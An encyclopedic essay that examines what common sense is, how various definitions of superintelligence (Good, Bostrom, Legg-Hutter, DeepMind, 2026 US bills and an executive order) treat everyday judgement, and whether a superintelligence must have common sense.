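# Superintelligence and common sense: what it would mean for a machine to exceed human judgement in everyday situations

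## Common sense and the standards for everyday judgement

Common sense is the knowledge that most adults share about objects, people and practical affairs, and the ability to use it. It includes knowing that a dropped glass will probably break, and that a neighbour carrying a sofa upstairs does not want to stop and chat. Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Everyday judgement, which is deciding what to do in an ordinary situation that needs no specialist training, seems to be one of those domains. What it would mean for a machine to be better at everyday judgement depends on what common sense is and what makes an everyday decision good.

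### An ability and a body of shared belief

Computer scientists have mostly treated common sense as an ability. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program called the advice taker, which would receive plain statements about its situation and work out how to act. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) defines a program as having common sense if it derives, unprompted, a wide enough range of the obvious consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In a later note, *Definition of common sense for Kay Mills* (1984), McCarthy separated common sense knowledge from common sense ability. The knowledge includes facts such as that an egg has a shell, and what happens if someone drops it. The ability is using such knowledge, along with what one can see, to decide what to do.

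Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge, gained from experience, effectively in pursuit of ordinary practical goals. They develop the definition in their book *Machines like Us* (2022). Being told to "use a little common sense" is a request to act differently, not to answer a trivia question such as whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear. They add that people don't use common sense all the time, since much of the day is routine. It comes in when something interrupts the routine, such as a closed road on the way to work, and it usually supplies a good enough next step before any slower analysis begins. The standard is modest, since people need only be "reasonably right almost all the time", as Brachman told TechTarget in *How common is commonsense AI?*, to cook dinner and walk the dog.

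Sociologists use the term for a stock of beliefs that a community holds in common. The dictionary entry *commonsense knowledge* gives a central place to Alfred Schutz, for whom people act on organised knowledge that they take for granted and do not ordinarily question. On this view, according to Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, a person has common sense only if their beliefs coincide with what the community holds. Even that isn't quite enough. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge need to know the local custom about who goes first, and each needs to know that the other knows it, or they will both wait. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat awareness of what others believe as a separate component, beside agreement with them. (How much people really share is a question for surveys, and until recently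 there was little evidence on it, as CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* notes.)

Shared beliefs can be false. Émile Durkheim thought sociology had to break free of common-sense perceptions, which he regarded as prejudices, and Marxists have held that much of common sense is ideology. An everyday example is the false belief, popular among home cooks, that searing a steak seals in the juices. A cook who learns that it doesn't will cook slightly better and agree slightly less with her neighbours. She then has more common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it, but slightly less by the sociologists' definition.

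Everyday situations also differ in their subject matter. Some are physical. If the flour is under the potatoes, you have to move the potatoes first. Some are social. *Beating Common Sense*, a survey of early applications, gives the example that a person who yells at you is probably angry. Others are practical, meaning that somebody has a goal and limited means, as when the oven fails an hour before the guests arrive. Practical situations tend to require both physical and social knowledge.

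Skill in one kind of situation does not guarantee skill in another. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. It makes a related distinction between embodied reasoning, which depends on physical interaction with one's surroundings, and the informal reasoning people use in everyday decisions and social life.

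### Why common sense was the hard part

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, machines lacked common sense. Brachman and Levesque repeat a saying in the field that AI systems rival the greatest experts but cannot do what a six-year-old does every day. The episodes below, which run from the 1950s to 2019, explain the problem's reputation for difficulty better than they describe present machines.

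McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* used the example of a traveller at a desk at home who has to reach the airport. The program was to conclude that the traveller should walk to the car. In the discussion after McCarthy's presentation, which was printed with the paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. McCarthy had left out the time of day, the distance and the speed of the car, and Bar-Hillel did not think any program could pick out the facts that bear on a problem from all the facts in the universe. McCarthy replied that he had simplified on purpose. He thought the small model already contained the conceptual difficulties and would be easy to extend once someone had solved them.

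One of those difficulties became known as the frame problem. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then carries into the garden. A child can tell that the object in the garden is now blue. But a logic program with one rule for painting (the object takes the new colour) and one for moving (the object takes the new position) can derive the object's final position but not its final colour, because nothing in its rules excludes a change of colour when an object is moved.

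The programmer can add a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, and another that painting it does not change its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly M × N extra rules. Describing a household with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would take close to 100,000 rules, almost all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged.

Researchers instead wanted a single default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot accommodate such a default, because in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. We assume that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, for example, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the object was moved into a pot of paint. Logicians developed systems that can withdraw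 conclusions, and after much difficulty the technical problem is more or less solved, according to the Encyclopedia.

Bar-Hillel's worry about relevance remained after the technical problem was resolved. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Checking every stored fact after every movement would take far too long, and checking only the relevant ones requires knowing which those are. Relevance depends on the job, so a robot making tea should register that the cup is ready to fill, while one cleaning the cupboard should register that the shelf is bare. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to an infinite regress, because recognising one context requires a broader context in which to interpret it. Philosophers still dispute the point, but much of the dispute assumes a machine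 that stores its beliefs as sentences and reasons over them. It's less clear how far it applies to other kinds of system.

Cyc, the computer scientist Doug Lenat's long-running project, tried to give a machine common sense by writing down the everyday facts that people leave unstated. According to *Beating Common Sense*, Lenat and Marvin Minsky both saw common sense as the bottleneck for intelligent machines and argued for amassing the knowledge directly. Cyc's builders gave it millions of items, including the fact that people who die stay dead, and by 2019 it had more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoning modules to combine them. It could draw intricate inferences about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*. Brachman and Levesque were not satisfied, because a person still had to pick the question and supply the situation. They considered Cyc a fancy calculator because it had no goals or history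 of its own and did nothing with its conclusions.

Levesque had meanwhile proposed a test using Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise the same, a trick such as picking the nearest noun will be right exactly half the time. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, put human accuracy at around 95%. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a set of related pronoun problems. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another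 had reached 90.1%.

Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the test, did not conclude that machines now had common sense. Simple word association was enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, since roofs, for example, are usually repaired and fallen trees removed. The enormous training texts may have already supplied some of the knowledge and reasoning that the test was meant to draw out. And a model tuned to resolve pronouns might apply the fact that large things don't fit into small ones only when resolving pronouns. They think their mistake was assuming that a machine must use common sense for this task because people do. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of roughly this in a 2011 email, predicting clever engineering tricks for one narrow type of sentence.

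This kind of reply risks making "common sense" mean whatever machines can't yet do, because researchers can disown each test as soon as a machine passes it. Kocijan and colleagues partly avoid this by saying they would be more impressed by a system that could give free-form answers about a long document, carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions, or show its understanding under interactive probing. Such tests are harder to mark, which is why the field had preferred tests based on pronouns.

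### Three ways to judge a decision

The trophy sentence has a right answer that practically everyone can see. Everyday decisions often have no such answer, and people who call one decision better than another may mean quite different things by "better".

Whether milk left on the kitchen counter overnight is safe to drink depends on the temperature, the hours and the bacteria, so everyone in the house can be wrong about it. The natural test for this kind of judgement is the outcome standard, which judges a decision by its results. Because a careless drinker may be lucky once, the standard works best over many similar decisions. Someone must also decide which results count and how much. For example, a rule of pouring away all milk that has been left out would prevent the illnesses but waste a lot of good milk. Once the weights are set, "better than human judgement" means getting better results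 than people do, and no fact about human opinion limits how much better those results can be.

The consensus standard judges a decision by whether most people in the community would agree with it. At a funeral, for example, a laugh during the eulogy may be just what the speaker hoped for, while the same laugh at the graveside may appal everyone. The graveside laugh is wrong largely because the mourners would find it wrong. Unlike the outcome standard, the consensus standard limits how much judgement can improve.

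Suppose a community is asked three questions about manners, and 90%, 80% and 70% of its members give the majority answer. A member picked at random will agree with the majority 80% of the time. A machine that always gives the majority answer will score 100%, so it does better than the typical member. It cannot do better than the majority, because the score measures agreement with the majority. Some of its answers would also be wrong in another community. Nguyen and colleagues criticise most common-sense benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) because their designers assume one correct answer where people disagree.

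A man is about to give up his job to write full time, and a friend who has read his novel thinks it is not good enough to publish. Should she tell him? Results matter, but how much a hurtful evening matters compared with two wasted years depends on him. A poll of the neighbours won't settle it either, since most of them may favour tact while he would rather know. The considered standard judges her decision by what the people affected would endorse once they knew the facts and had had time to think. His first reaction is not decisive, because he might be furious that night but grateful months later.

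By this standard, a machine exceeds human judgement if it comes closer to a person's own considered view than their friends would, or than they would themselves in the heat of the moment. A machine could conceivably do that, but it would be hard to verify. Nobody can observe what the person would have thought under better conditions, and if they later agree with the advice, that may only show that the machine was persuasive. The decision may also affect other people, such as a family that lives on the person's salary.

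The standards can also give different results in a single case. A machine might correctly work out that milk left out overnight is harmless because the kitchen was near freezing. A host who serves it to guests and tells them it was left out will do well by the outcome standard, at least for the guests' health, but badly by the consensus standard. A claim that a system has better judgement than people is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard.

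### The questions about superintelligence

Two claims connect common sense with superintelligence. The first is that nothing without common sense can be superintelligent, whatever else it can do. The second is that nothing can do better than common sense in everyday matters. A person can hold either claim without the other.

The floor matters more because abilities need not rise together, so a machine that can do advanced mathematics can't necessarily be trusted with an everyday task. A jagged profile is a pattern of ability far above people on some tasks and below them on others that people find easy. The saying about experts and six-year-olds describes an early version of this pattern, and Song and colleagues find it in language models, which combine impressive results with failures in seemingly simple scenarios. Some models, for instance, solved standard puzzles about what another person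 believes but made mistakes when researchers changed the puzzles slightly. Many of the studies in their survey tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so researchers would need to test current models to find out how jagged the profile still is.

People constantly delegate decisions, and they don't always choose the best judge available. They let a friend order for the table or a navigation app pick the route. Someone might accept that a machine would order better and still want the friend to do it, or might rely on a mediocre app because the choice of route matters little.

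The remaining questions are whether a superintelligence must have common sense, whether it can exceed common sense and by which standard, and which everyday decisions people should hand over to it.

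## What the word superintelligence is taken to denote

Some definitions of superintelligence directly imply that it requires common sense. Others leave the question open, and one, now in official use in Washington, allows a machine without common sense to qualify. These differences mostly result from small words such as "all", "most" and "virtually".

### From Good to Bostrom

The oldest definition still in circulation comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which calls a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore beat the best person at every intellectual activity. Good was mainly interested in machine design, because a machine that designs machines better than people do could design an even better one. That argument doesn't require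 the machine to know anything about cooking or neighbours, but his definition does require such knowledge if working out what to cook for a guest who can't eat gluten counts as an intellectual activity. Plenty of people would hesitate to call it one, so the definition can be read as leaving out everyday judgement even though it seems to cover everything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a clearer definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom and social skills". He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By that reasoning, lacking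 an ability that nearly every adult has can disqualify something from being a superintelligence.

General wisdom differs somewhat from common sense. A person can be wise about marriage but unable to work out another route when the road to work is closed. Still, the 1998 definition would be hard to apply to a machine that regularly gets simple practical matters wrong.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dropped the examples and defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" permits a few unspecified exceptions, and whether everyday judgement could be one of them depends on how one counts domains. It is at most one domain among dozens if domains are university departments, but it is involved in most of them if they are the activities of an ordinary day.

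The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom gives the example of such a mind watching a friend drop a teacup. At ten thousand times human speed, a fall of half a second would seem to last almost an hour and a half, which is long enough to think about where the pieces will go. By definition, this mind has the common sense of a human mind, but that common sense need not be better than ours, because the definition only requires that the mind have more time to use it.

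A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds anything that exists now. Bostrom points out that such a collective need not be wise, by which he means able to get the important things approximately right. He imagines an organisation that can run most businesses and invent most technologies yet misjudges a few of the biggest questions. His 1998 definition of superintelligence included general wisdom, but by 2014 he allowed a form that might lack it.

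Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. Being smarter doesn't bring good everyday judgement in someone else's society, at least not straight away. A person placed in a troop of chimpanzees would be by far the cleverest animal there, but would probably mishandle the grooming and the rank order.

### An average over every possible task

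The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to measure intelligence without using humans as the standard. Their measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), averages performance over every task that a computer could set. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses this measure as the formal background to its own definition.

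A task here is an environment with a rule for scoring what happens in it. The agent acts, the environment changes and returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. For an agent π in an environment μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, scaled to between 0 and 1.

Each task also gets a weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. The weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so every extra bit halves it. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all computable environments, of weight times score:

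Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Suppose the only tasks were two small games, with programs of 2 and 3 bits, and hosting a dinner party, with a program of 12 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4,096. A machine that scores 0.9 on both games and 0.1 on the dinner gets a total of about 0.3375. A person who scores 0.6 on both games and 0.9 on the dinner gets less, about 0.2252. Learning to host flawlessly would add only about 0.0002 to the machine's total.

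Twelve bits is also far too low an estimate for a dinner party. "Simple" in this measure means short to write down as a program, which has little to do with what people find simple. Noughts and crosses takes a few lines, but a kitchen with two children and a dog in it needs at least some physics of liquids and crumbs, and a model of how the children and the dog behave.

The sum also covers mostly worlds unlike ours. It includes every computable rule for giving rewards, so for each kitchen where the agent scores by keeping the glasses whole, there is another where it scores by smashing them. In other kitchens, dropped glasses float. Knowing that a dropped glass will probably break doesn't help the agent in many of these worlds.

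Genewein and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They suggest restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. With a strict restriction, the theory would lose many of its guarantees about the best possible agent, but everyday matters would count for much more. The weights already depend on the programming language used to measure length, so a language with a built-in command for kitchens would give more weight to tasks involving them. Genewein and colleagues also stress that they don't use the score literally, and that a real system's abilities may be jagged compared with people's even though the measure rises smoothly with computing power.

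An average can hide a weakness even when the weights are equal. For example, a student with nine marks of 100 and one of 10 averages 91. The Legg-Hutter measure also sets no threshold for superintelligence. It ranks agents along a continuum, with an ideal agent that no computer can run at the far end.

### Grading one domain at a time

One can grade a machine separately in each domain instead of averaging across domains. Some writers on AI safety use a scale with five grades. A subhuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most. A weakly superhuman machine beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. A strongly superhuman machine beats everyone by a wide margin, and an optimal one does as well as anything could. A superintelligent machine must be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

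Without the word "optimal", a machine could be denied the title of superintelligence for failing to beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, which nobody can do. Some practical questions are similar. If the flour is under the potatoes, the full answer is to move the potatoes first, and a machine can only equal people at giving it. A good average elsewhere doesn't make up for getting such a question wrong, so this scale makes the floor true by definition.

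People who use the scale usually add a condition they call efficiency. A superintelligence may be wrong, but no person should be able to predict which way it will be wrong, or find a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it chose. If a machine is trying to make an evening a success, and a guest can see that its plan to seat a divorced couple side by side will spoil it, the machine is probably not superintelligent. If a successful evening is not one of its goals, the seating plan is not evidence about its ability.

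Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how their performance compares with that of skilled adults. Above an "emerging" level, a competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a few, and a general version, for a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is the general version of the superhuman level.

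Percentiles measure skill at chess or medicine better than they measure common sense. If nearly all adults get 19 or 20 out of 20 simple practical questions right, the median adult and the best one are at most one question apart. A machine that gets 18 could rank near the bottom, and no machine can outperform the people who get all 20. To be general at the top level, a machine must also cover a wide range of tasks, but it can miss a few.

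*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) collects several definitions of AGI, which matter here because a superintelligence would presumably be at least an AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This covers everyday judgement only where paid work requires it, and the word "most" means a system could qualify without being able to do the work of carers or removal workers, who need such judgement all day. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI as being able to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can, which would be hard to achieve without common sense.

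*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and general knowledge, each worth a tenth of the total score. Commonsense knowledge is one part of general knowledge, alongside subjects such as history and science, so it accounts for less than a tenth. Other parts of everyday judgement, such as working out what somebody else believes, fall under reasoning.

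The overall score is an average, so a system could lose all its marks for commonsense knowledge and still score over 90%. But Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, so a system can't qualify by making up for weakness in one ability with strength in another.

### Outdoing a whole field of experts

The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues sets a higher bar than any of these. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) as exceeding large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify as ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain.

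One proposed threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform this group, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The threshold specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. With good enough tools, they could always match an ASI by first building one and then giving it the task.

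Ten thousand experts are a much higher bar than one for proving theorems, but it's hard to see what the other 9,999 would add to a decision about whether to wake a sleeping baby because a grandparent has arrived. Genewein and colleagues allow for this by defining a group's performance as the best it could achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. On many practical matters, the bar a machine has to clear then drops to about one sensible person who knows the family.

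They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this definition aside partly because it could set a much higher bar, and partly because it wrongly suggests that people would have no role left. Even if people had no thinking to contribute, they would still have to use the system to produce things they find useful and worthwhile. For example, whether a birthday present is good depends on the person who receives it.

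According to the report, even a system that only matches experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, because no individual is an expert in everything.

### Speed of learning instead of breadth

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the search for generality is a mistake because people are not general either. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, who is bad at chess compared with a computer and seems good only because other people are worse. Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention, and that within real limits people can handle only a small fraction of possible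 problems.

One critique argues that a definition should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that each existing definition fails at least one of these tests. On this view, definitions modelled on people are inconsistent because they call humans general when humans are specialised. Legg and Hutter's definition is judged infeasible because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. The critique also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single method works best on every problem. But that theorem treats all problems alike, while Legg and Hutter give simpler problems more weight, so one agent can have a higher average score than another. The objection about feasibility is stronger, because no computer can run the agent with the highest score.

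One proposal replaces AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this if it can learn to outperform people at any important task they can do, and can also do tasks that people cannot do at all. It is measured by how quickly the system adapts to a new task. A system that gets practical questions wrong today could still qualify if a little practice would correct this.

Whether a superintelligence must be able to learn everyday judgement depends on what counts as important. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with things people do easily, such as walking, but have less trouble with some things people find hard, such as chess. They explain it by evolution, since the abilities most natural to us are those that mattered most for survival. On this account, everyday judgement is an important human speciality. They also speak well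 of a test by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

But they also recommend specialised systems, arguing that a system covering unrelated tasks has less capacity for each. That could lead to one system for kitchens, another for proteins, and no single machine with good all-round judgement. Learning speed is also harder to measure in social life than in chess, where every game ends in a result. A person who gives tactless advice may never find out that it was tactless, and even someone who learns tact quickly offends a few people first.

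### The word in politics and law

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It concerns AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's 2014 wording. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), dated 24 March, quotes the statement's demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. They want a prohibition, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and before there is strong public support. A call of this kind does not depend much on exactly where superintelligence begins.

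The definition matters more in a statute. On 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, announced a proposed permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defined superintelligence as AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Matching people over a broad range is about what others mean by AGI. When the two unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition was stricter and required a system to exceed people "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026).

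Neither version mentions practical or social judgement, and "most" allows a system to have little of either. Both versions also count a system as superintelligent if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. Doing that might well take a good understanding of people, but the definition doesn't require it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. If it did pass, whether a developer faced a serious charge could depend on what counts as a domain.

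Another Senate bill, S. 2938, ties superintelligence to long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, according to the summary on CongressDocket. The autonomy requirement bears more directly on common sense, because a machine that works alone for weeks will meet unexpected obstacles with nobody there to suggest a way round them.

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Common Dreams, he had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't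 require changes to existing regulations or contracts.

The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition, which section 3 takes from section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. An order of January 2025, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, had used the same definition for "artificial intelligence". The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people have set. This includes spam filters, so a federal agency may describe its spam filter as Super Intelligence, even though the Sanders-Casar bill would not apply to it.

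Section 3 also gives the president's science adviser 60 days, which ended on 28 November 2026, to draft a new statutory definition. The draft is supposed to reflect the capabilities in the order's opening section, which describes frontier systems as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity in science, medicine and nearly every other domain. That passage is about machines that help people do more, and it doesn't require a machine to surpass anyone at everyday tasks or any others.

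*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order leaves open whether the draft will become public. If the White House has a draft, it does not seem to have published it.

The order places no duties on private companies. Trump has since claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, will make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details.

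### One system under each definition

Suppose a system outdoes every expert in mathematics and biology but gets one in eight simple practical questions wrong, while ordinary adults get one in twenty wrong. If ten such questions come up in a day and the mistakes are independent, the system has about a 74% chance of making at least one mistake, and an adult has about a 40% chance.

Most definitions exclude this system regardless of its common sense, because they require superiority in virtually all fields and it has that in only two. A system that also outperforms every expert in law, engineering, economics and the other specialist fields, but has the same weakness in practical questions, is harder to classify.

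| Definition | Is the broader system superintelligent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | It doesn't surpass people in all intellectual activities, if practical questions count as one |
| Bostrom (1998) | Probably not | General wisdom is among the fields he names |
| Bostrom (2014) | Unclear | "Virtually all domains" may or may not allow this exception |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | The measure gives a score and no threshold |
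| Subhuman-to-optimal scale | No | It is subhuman in one domain |
| Morris and colleagues | Arguably | It beats everyone over a wide range of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not even AGI | A well-educated adult has better practical knowledge |
| Genewein and colleagues | Probably not | One sensible person beats it in much of daily life |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Depends | What matters is how fast it could learn |
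| Sanders-Casar bill, 23 September | Yes | It exceeds people across most domains |
| Executive order | Yes | It is AI |

The entries for Bostrom's 2014 definition and for Genewein and colleagues could each be reversed. If practical judgement is one domain beside law and engineering, a system could fail in it, succeed in dozens of others, and still satisfy "virtually all". But if most domains require practical judgement, the failures affect those domains too. An engineer has to notice that the client wants a cheaper bridge, and a lawyer that the witness is frightened. A system that missed such things one time in eight might not outdo the experts in those fields, in which case the system in the example could not exist. Genewein and colleagues speak of tasks and domains of human activity, which favours the stricter reading.

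The Sanders-Casar bill might cover even the narrower system, which excels only in mathematics and biology. Two fields aren't most domains, but a system better at biology than any living biologist might be able to destroy humanity. That capability alone would meet the bill's definition, even if the system had poor judgement in everyday situations.

A test based on Goldfeder and colleagues' view would have to let the system practise. If a day of corrections cut its error rate from one in eight to one in a thousand, its first score would hardly count against it. But skill at mathematics would not make up for an error rate that stayed the same after a year of corrections, as long as everyday judgement is among the things that matter.

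## Whether a superintelligence must have common sense

Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether a machine that gets simple practical questions wrong could still qualify. People who hold the floor view, that nothing without common sense can be superintelligent, give three arguments for it. Some say that common sense is part of what general intelligence means. Others say that a machine without it would fail at anything ambitious outside a laboratory. Still others make a safety argument, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too sensible to carry out its instructions in an absurd way. Any of these arguments could be right even if the others are wrong, but the safety argument would establish far more than the other two.

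### The argument from the word "general"

Plenty of intelligent people know no chemistry, so a mind can be intelligent despite a gap in one subject. Common sense is different because people fall back on it when their specialist knowledge runs out. Knowing the piano doesn't tell a teacher how to respond to a pupil who arrives in tears because her dog has died. A teacher who simply started on the scales would seem to lack something more basic than knowledge of another subject. A mind with every speciality but no common sense would have the same problem whenever a situation belonged to no speciality, or to two at once.

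In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) describe a similar ability as moving between frames, where a frame determines what is relevant to a problem. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and may stop playing if something more important comes up. A chess program can do neither, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon consider moving between frames an important feature of general intelligence.

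The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, likewise treats working out what a speaker intends as part of intelligence, not as an extra that engineers might forget to install. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, complains that Legg and Hutter's formal definition of intelligence replaces the word's ordinary meaning without making it clearer. Loosemore thinks a definition should start from what the seven billion intelligent beings that already exist do.

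This is a reasonable case for saying that "general intelligence" implies common sense, but a machine might be smarter than people without being better at everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. If being smarter required being better at everything, people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

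A machine that was far better than people at strategy and engineering but very bad at everyday situations, such as a children's party, might not count as a superintelligence. It could still outmanoeuvre everyone who said it didn't count. Whether such a machine could exist is an empirical question that we can't settle by defining the term.

### Large goals in an open world

Computers play the board game Go far better than people do. In the Future of Life Institute's recorded conversation *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), Russell lists how Go differs from ordinary life. A Go player can see the whole board and knows all the rules. Each turn offers a couple of hundred legal moves, and the game ends after a couple of hundred turns. In ordinary life, much is hidden and people have to learn the rules as they go. A person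 also has about 600 muscles and could in principle activate each of them about ten times a second, which makes 6,000 commands a second, or nearly two trillion over a ten-year plan.

People don't plan for every detail. They notice the few things that matter and rely on common sense when a routine breaks down. Any machine with a large goal, such as building a railway, will run into events that nobody listed beforehand. A bridge may be closed, a supplier may say "I'll see what I can do" and mean no, or a landowner who has agreed to sell may have a brother who owns half the field. A machine that can't cope with such events will stall or blunder before it gets to the difficult engineering. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has also argued that a machine needs common sense to pursue large goals in the open world.

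Suppose the railway project meets 100 unforeseen obstacles, and mishandling any one of them would ruin it. If the machine has an independent 95% chance of handling each one correctly, its chance of getting past all of them is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. If its chance at each obstacle were 99.9%, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

People probably get everyday matters right less than 99.9% of the time, but they can still build railways because few mistakes are fatal and somebody usually notices them in time. A machine could rely on this too, but it takes common sense to notice that a landowner has stopped returning calls and to guess why.

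A machine also can't solve this problem by thinking alone. Pinker argues that a real system has to learn about objects and people by dealing with them, one domain at a time, and that the pace of events in the world limits how quickly it can do this. Even if a machine thinks a million times faster than a person, someone still has to make the offer and wait to see how the landowner's brother reacts.

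A superintelligence might manage without anything like human common sense. Language models beat the Winograd test, as the first section described, but its designers weren't convinced that the models had used common sense. A railway-building machine might likewise rely on enormous records of past projects, though it's unclear whether these would help with events unlike any in the records. But if the machine handled unforeseen events as well as people do, it would have common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it, because their definition doesn't specify a mechanism.

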